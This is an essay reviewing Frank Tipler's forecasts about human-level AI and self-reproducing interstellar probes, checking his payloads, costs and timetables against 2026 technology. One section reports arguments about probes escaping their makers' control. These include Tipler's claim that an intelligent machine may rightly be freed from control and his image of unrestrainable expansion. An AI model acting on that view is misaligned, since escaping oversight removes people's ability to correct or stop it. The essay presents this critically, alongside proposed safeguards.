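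The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Human-level AI has therefore arrived unevenly. 2030 now looks too late a date for mathematics, but models still have to improve at controlling a body before then.

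Most people who made forecasts after modern AI appeared were too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and expert forecasters underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Tipler's forecast of 2030 has held up much better than the "century or so" he attributed to most computer experts in 2007.

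## Self-reproducing probes and the timetable for leaving the solar system

Tipler's probe needs both human-level AI and a body that can mine an asteroid and turn it into a second spacecraft, including the computer. He had worked out the self-reproducing body fourteen years before *The Physics of Immortality*, when he was trying to show that humans are alone in the galaxy.

### The probe and the argument against aliens

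He made the case in a 1980 paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, which a Catalan magazine reprinted as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981). Besides its universal constructor, the probe carries an engine to slow it down at the target star and a smaller engine or solar sail for moving around there. It builds copies of itself and its rocket from asteroids and comets, which contain both metals and hydrocarbons and should exist around almost any star, so its owners pay only for the first probe. Once it has made enough copies, it studies its surroundings and radios the results home.

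The probe would grow people from the DNA data it carries by assembling a fertilized egg from raw chemicals and bringing the embryo to term in an artificial womb. Robot nannies would raise the first children. If the star had no suitable planet, the probe would build them a space station. Tipler preferred data to frozen cells because nobody had shown that frozen cells could survive such a long flight. If the data took up too much memory, Earth could send it by radio after the probe arrived.

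With the chemical rockets of the 1970s, a probe would take more than 10,000 years to reach even a nearby star, and its descendants would take up to 300 million years to explore the galaxy. At a twentieth of the speed of light, exploring the galaxy would take 4 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so probes from any earlier civilization should be here by now. Tipler saw none and concluded that there had been no such civilization. He put the chance that the first probe had arrived within the previous twenty years at about one in a billion. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that a single civilization sending probes would be enough, so the argument does not depend on most aliens bothering to do so.

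Tipler made the idea of self-reproducing probes famous, but he didn't originate it. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Freitas made the first detailed engineering analysis of a self-reproducing interstellar probe in 1979 and 1980.

In his 1980 paper, Tipler wrote that computer experts expected a self-copying machine with human-level intelligence within a hundred years, or by about 2080. Jonathan Katz of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that a hundred years was "long enough that one won't be around to be proven wrong". His objection appeared in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a set of readers' letters in Physics Today about Tipler's argument. Katz added that no existing machine was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus.

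### From a thousand tons to 100 grams

By 1994 Tipler expected a launch by about 2050, with a much smaller payload than he had once assumed. In the Physics Today letters, the astronomer Frank Drake guessed that a probe with its own mining and refining equipment would weigh hundreds of tons. In reply, Tipler assumed 1,000 tons and estimated that sending it to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would cost about $100 trillion. In the book the payload weighs 100 grams, one ten-millionth of his earlier figure.

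The difference is nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. Tipler relied on the engineer Eric Drexler's conclusion that a universal constructor could consist of less than a few billion atoms. At one bit per atom, a 100-gram payload could store about 10^24 bits. Tipler allowed 10^20 bits to simulate one person and everything that keeps that person alive, so the payload could carry a city of 10,000 people as software.

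Tipler gave two designs for carrying the payload. The faster one, which he adapted from the physicist Robert Forward, uses a sail that a laser pushes, so the ship needs no fuel. The sail is a hexagon 8 kilometres across, and the whole craft weighs 1 kilogram. A 250-gigawatt laser orbiting the Sun brings it to 90% of the speed of light in about six weeks, and a huge mesh lens keeps the beam narrow. Near the target star, the sail splits in two. The outer part reflects the laser light back onto the inner part, slowing it and the payload.

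Tipler put the cost at $260 billion, about five times that of the Apollo programme. He counted $1 billion per gigawatt, the price of a nuclear power plant in 1993, and guessed $10 billion for a metal asteroid to make the lens from. He left out labour because self-copying machines would do the building. He didn't price the sail, which would be hard to make. It would average about 20 micrograms per square metre. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, weighs nearly 40 times as much, so the sail would have to be mostly holes.

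Tipler expected people to become rich enough to pay for a probe. Over the previous 150 years, materials had become cheaper relative to wages, which made the average person about twenty times wealthier. After another 400 years of this, spending $250 billion would feel like spending $80 million. Several hundred people already had $80 million, so he concluded that a probe would "definitely be launched within a few centuries". His forecast assumes that a 150-year trend will continue for another 400 years and that somebody will want to spend the money this way.

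The slower ship, another of Forward's designs, gives the earlier date. It uses a little antihydrogen to heat liquid hydrogen, which shoots out of the back of the rocket. The heat comes from antimatter touching ordinary matter, which turns both entirely into energy. Tipler wrote that 1.6 kilograms of hydrogen and 3.6 milligrams of antihydrogen would bring the 100-gram payload to a tenth of the speed of light and stop it at the other end. He hoped that mass production would bring the price of antihydrogen down to $1 million a milligram, so the trip would cost about $4 million. He thought at least a million people alive could afford that.

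| Design | Speed, as a fraction of light's | Travel time to Proxima Centauri | Tipler's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical rocket (1980 paper) | 0.0003 | about 14,000 years | under $1 billion |
| Nuclear pulse rocket | 0.16 | 27 years | $200 trillion |
| Laser sail | 0.9 | 5 years | $260 billion |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.1 | 43 years | $4 million |

Tipler's antimatter figures can't be right. A 100-gram payload at a tenth of the speed of light has about 45 trillion joules of kinetic energy, while 3.6 milligrams of antimatter releases only about 0.65 trillion joules. Reaching that speed and stopping again with 1.6 kilograms of hydrogen would take about 2 grams of antimatter, even with no energy wasted. Tipler probably wrote milligrams instead of grams. At his price, 3.6 grams would cost $3.6 billion, which is still far cheaper than the laser sail but more than most private buyers could afford.

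The price was also only a hope. Tipler reported that antiprotons cost about a dollar per billion in 1993, which is roughly $600 billion a milligram. At that rate, 3.6 grams would cost more than $2,000 trillion, well over fifteen times the world's current annual output.

Tipler thought the antimatter rocket could fly by the end of the 1990s if it had a payload, so his launch date depended on the payload. He expected molecular constructors to exist by the time a machine could pass the Turing test, in 2030, and a probe to leave by about 2050. He gave no separate calculation for the constructors and only pointed to how fast nanotechnology was developing.

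### How long the galaxy would take

Tipler estimated that a probe would need fifty years to copy itself, based on how long existing things take to reproduce. People take twenty to thirty years. The United States took about three hundred years to industrialize, but most of that time was spent learning how. Japan and Germany already had that knowledge when they rebuilt their industries after the Second World War, which took them a decade.

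He then added ten years to travel ten light-years, for a total of sixty. At that rate, a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 600,000 years to settle. But only the laser sail can cover ten light-years in about ten years. The antimatter rocket, on which he based the 2050 launch, takes a hundred years. At that speed, each step takes 150 years and settling the galaxy takes 1.5 million. A probe that left in 2050 would reach Proxima Centauri in about 2093 and start sending out copies by about 2143.

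The fifty-year timetable poses another problem for the laser sail. Its copies cannot leave until the probe has built a new laser and a new lens, and Tipler put the lens at 2 trillion tons. To grow from 100 grams to that mass in fifty years, the machinery would have to double about 54 times, or once every eleven months. Bacteria double far faster when they have food, so this rate isn't absurd, but the machinery would have to sustain it without help in an unfamiliar asteroid belt.

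Tipler's argument about aliens still holds after the correction, because 1.5 million years is very short compared with the age of the galaxy. The astrophysicist Michael Hart had made a similar argument in 1975, without the self-copying machines. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he estimated 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light with no stops, and 2 million years with time for each colony to establish itself. In 2007 Tipler gave "a few million years" for probes at that speed.

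### Sagan and Newman's objection

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. As Centauri Dreams summarizes their paper, probes that copy themselves without limit would spread like a virus and endanger everyone, including their makers. By now they would have used up a large and obvious share of the galaxy's raw materials. Since nobody sees this happening, Sagan and Newman concluded that advanced civilizations recognize the danger and don't build such probes. They also expected these civilizations to destroy any probes that others launched. They assumed a much faster rate of copying than Tipler did, which makes the damage look worse.

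The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised a related worry in his letter to Physics Today: cosmic rays would gradually alter the machines' instructions, and some copies might change their goals or come back to attack their makers. He concluded that a society that could plan a thousand years ahead would keep its machines close to home.

In 1980 Tipler offered three answers to the problem of probes escaping their makers' control. The makers could build the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them would not work. They could have the probes establish a colony of the makers' own species at each star, and the colonists would destroy any machine that escaped. Or they could accept the loss of control, because, he argued, an intelligent machine is a person with the same right to freedom as its inventors. In 2007 he added that our biological descendants will also escape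 our control, and nobody gives up having children because of that.

In 1994 Tipler relied mostly on the argument from rights. He compared Sagan and Newman's proposal with Hitler's attempt to stop everyone who wasn't "Aryan" from reproducing. But Sagan and Newman were worried about what the machines would do, not what they were made of. Tipler's own 2007 forecast does little to ease that worry. He expected spacefaring life to look like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", and wrote that no government could restrain it because orders travel no faster than light. He considered this necessary for life to survive.

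Engineers have since worked on the first of Tipler's answers. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), the space engineer Alex Ellery describes a counter that would make a probe's memory break down after a set number of copies. It is modelled on the ends of chromosomes, which in most human cells get shorter with every division until the cell can no longer divide. Ellery admits that cancer cells get around this natural limit and that probes would need several layers of protection.

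### The hardware by 2026

Tipler cited NASA's Pluto Fast Flyby as his example of how small and cheap spacecraft were becoming. It was to weigh 110 kilograms, cost about $400 million, leave in February 1999 and arrive seven years later. NASA never flew it. Its successor, New Horizons, left in January 2006, weighed 478 kilograms, cost more than $700 million and took nine and a half years to reach Pluto.

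Self-copying machines are much further behind. Tipler cited a 1980 NASA study which estimated that engineers could build robot constructors within twenty years if someone paid for the work. NASA didn't fund it, so the estimate was never properly tested. *More Recent Developments*, a history of the field up to about 2020, describes machines that copy themselves by joining ready-made modules in specially prepared surroundings. 3D printers could not yet make a whole robot, including its motors, electronics and power supply, without help. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had pointed out in 1967 that a machine's independence depends on how much its surroundings have to supply. Tipler's probe would have only sunlight and rock to work with.

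Ellery is trying to build machines that can manage with that. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* (2019) describes his group's work on printing complete robots from material found in space. His design for a self-copying probe relies on electric motors and vacuum tubes, the glass components that computers used before transistors. Vacuum tubes are much easier to make than microchips, but a computer built from them could not run anything like a modern AI. The chips that can run one come from some of the most complicated factories on Earth, where a single machine for printing circuits can weigh 150 tons. A probe that ran an AI on such chips would have to reproduce that industry at every star.

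Tipler expected molecular constructors to solve this by building the computer atom by atom, but nobody has made such a constructor. Chemists have built single-molecule motors, work that won three of them a Nobel Prize in 2016, and in 2017 a team in Manchester made a molecular machine that could produce any of four versions of one chemical. But a universal constructor has to make everything, including itself. AI may speed up this research as it has sped up mathematics, and the 2050 date now depends heavily on whether it does.

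Growing the colonists has also proved harder than Tipler's experts expected. In 1980 he cited biologists who thought people might know how to synthesize a living cell in about thirty years, and in 1994 he again gave thirty years. In 2010 Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell rather than building a whole cell. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in artificial wombs for four weeks. No one has made a human egg from stored data or grown a baby from fertilization to birth outside a body.

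Antimatter is still very scarce. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can supply its experiments with about 30 million antiprotons every two minutes. At that rate, it would need roughly 75 million years of continuous operation to make a milligram. In 1999 NASA put the price of antihydrogen at $62.5 billion a milligram, and nobody has built the factories that were supposed to bring it down to $1 million. According to a 2022 propulsion study that Ellery summarizes, antimatter rockets are beyond present technology.

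Japan showed in 2010 that light sails work by flying one between the planets, pushed by sunlight. But the most powerful continuous lasers ever built produce a few megawatts, about a hundred-thousandth of what Tipler's sail needs. The most serious attempt to go further was Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with $100 million for research. It would have used a laser of about 100 gigawatts to send craft weighing a few grams past the nearest stars at a fifth of the speed of light. The craft could not have stopped or built copies of themselves. By 2025 the project was on hold, with most of the money unspent.

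### Who will settle the Moon and Mars

In 2015 Tipler predicted that AIs would arrive long before any human colony on the Moon or Mars, and that they would settle both worlds instead, or perhaps take them apart for materials. He also predicted that no flesh-and-blood human would ever cross interstellar space.

Moravec also expected machines to take over space. He had discussed thinking machines and space together in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), although he thought computers at the time were "still much stupider than people in most areas". In his book *Robot* (1999), he imagined that companies run entirely by robots would move off the Earth for more room and energy. He placed the rise of such companies around 2050 and the great expansion into space in 2100 and beyond. His machines leave for business reasons, so his forecast doesn't depend on a theory about the end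 of the universe. His dates for space are close to Tipler's for the first launch, but much less exact.

Neither people nor AIs have settled another world. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, which shows that they can live in space for long periods, but only with regular deliveries of food and spare parts. The United States and China aim to land astronauts on the Moon by about 2030 and to build bases there afterwards. Crewed flights to Mars have no firm date.

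Robots already do nearly all the work beyond the Moon, and they are becoming more independent. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove a route on Mars that Anthropic's Claude had planned. But Claude ran on Earth, and engineers checked the route before sending it. The rover can't repair itself or make even a spare wheel. Space agencies plan to use robots to prepare for astronauts, whereas Tipler expected robots to make astronauts unnecessary. A crewed base that depended on supplies from Earth would not prove him wrong, because he was predicting who would settle these worlds rather than who would visit them.
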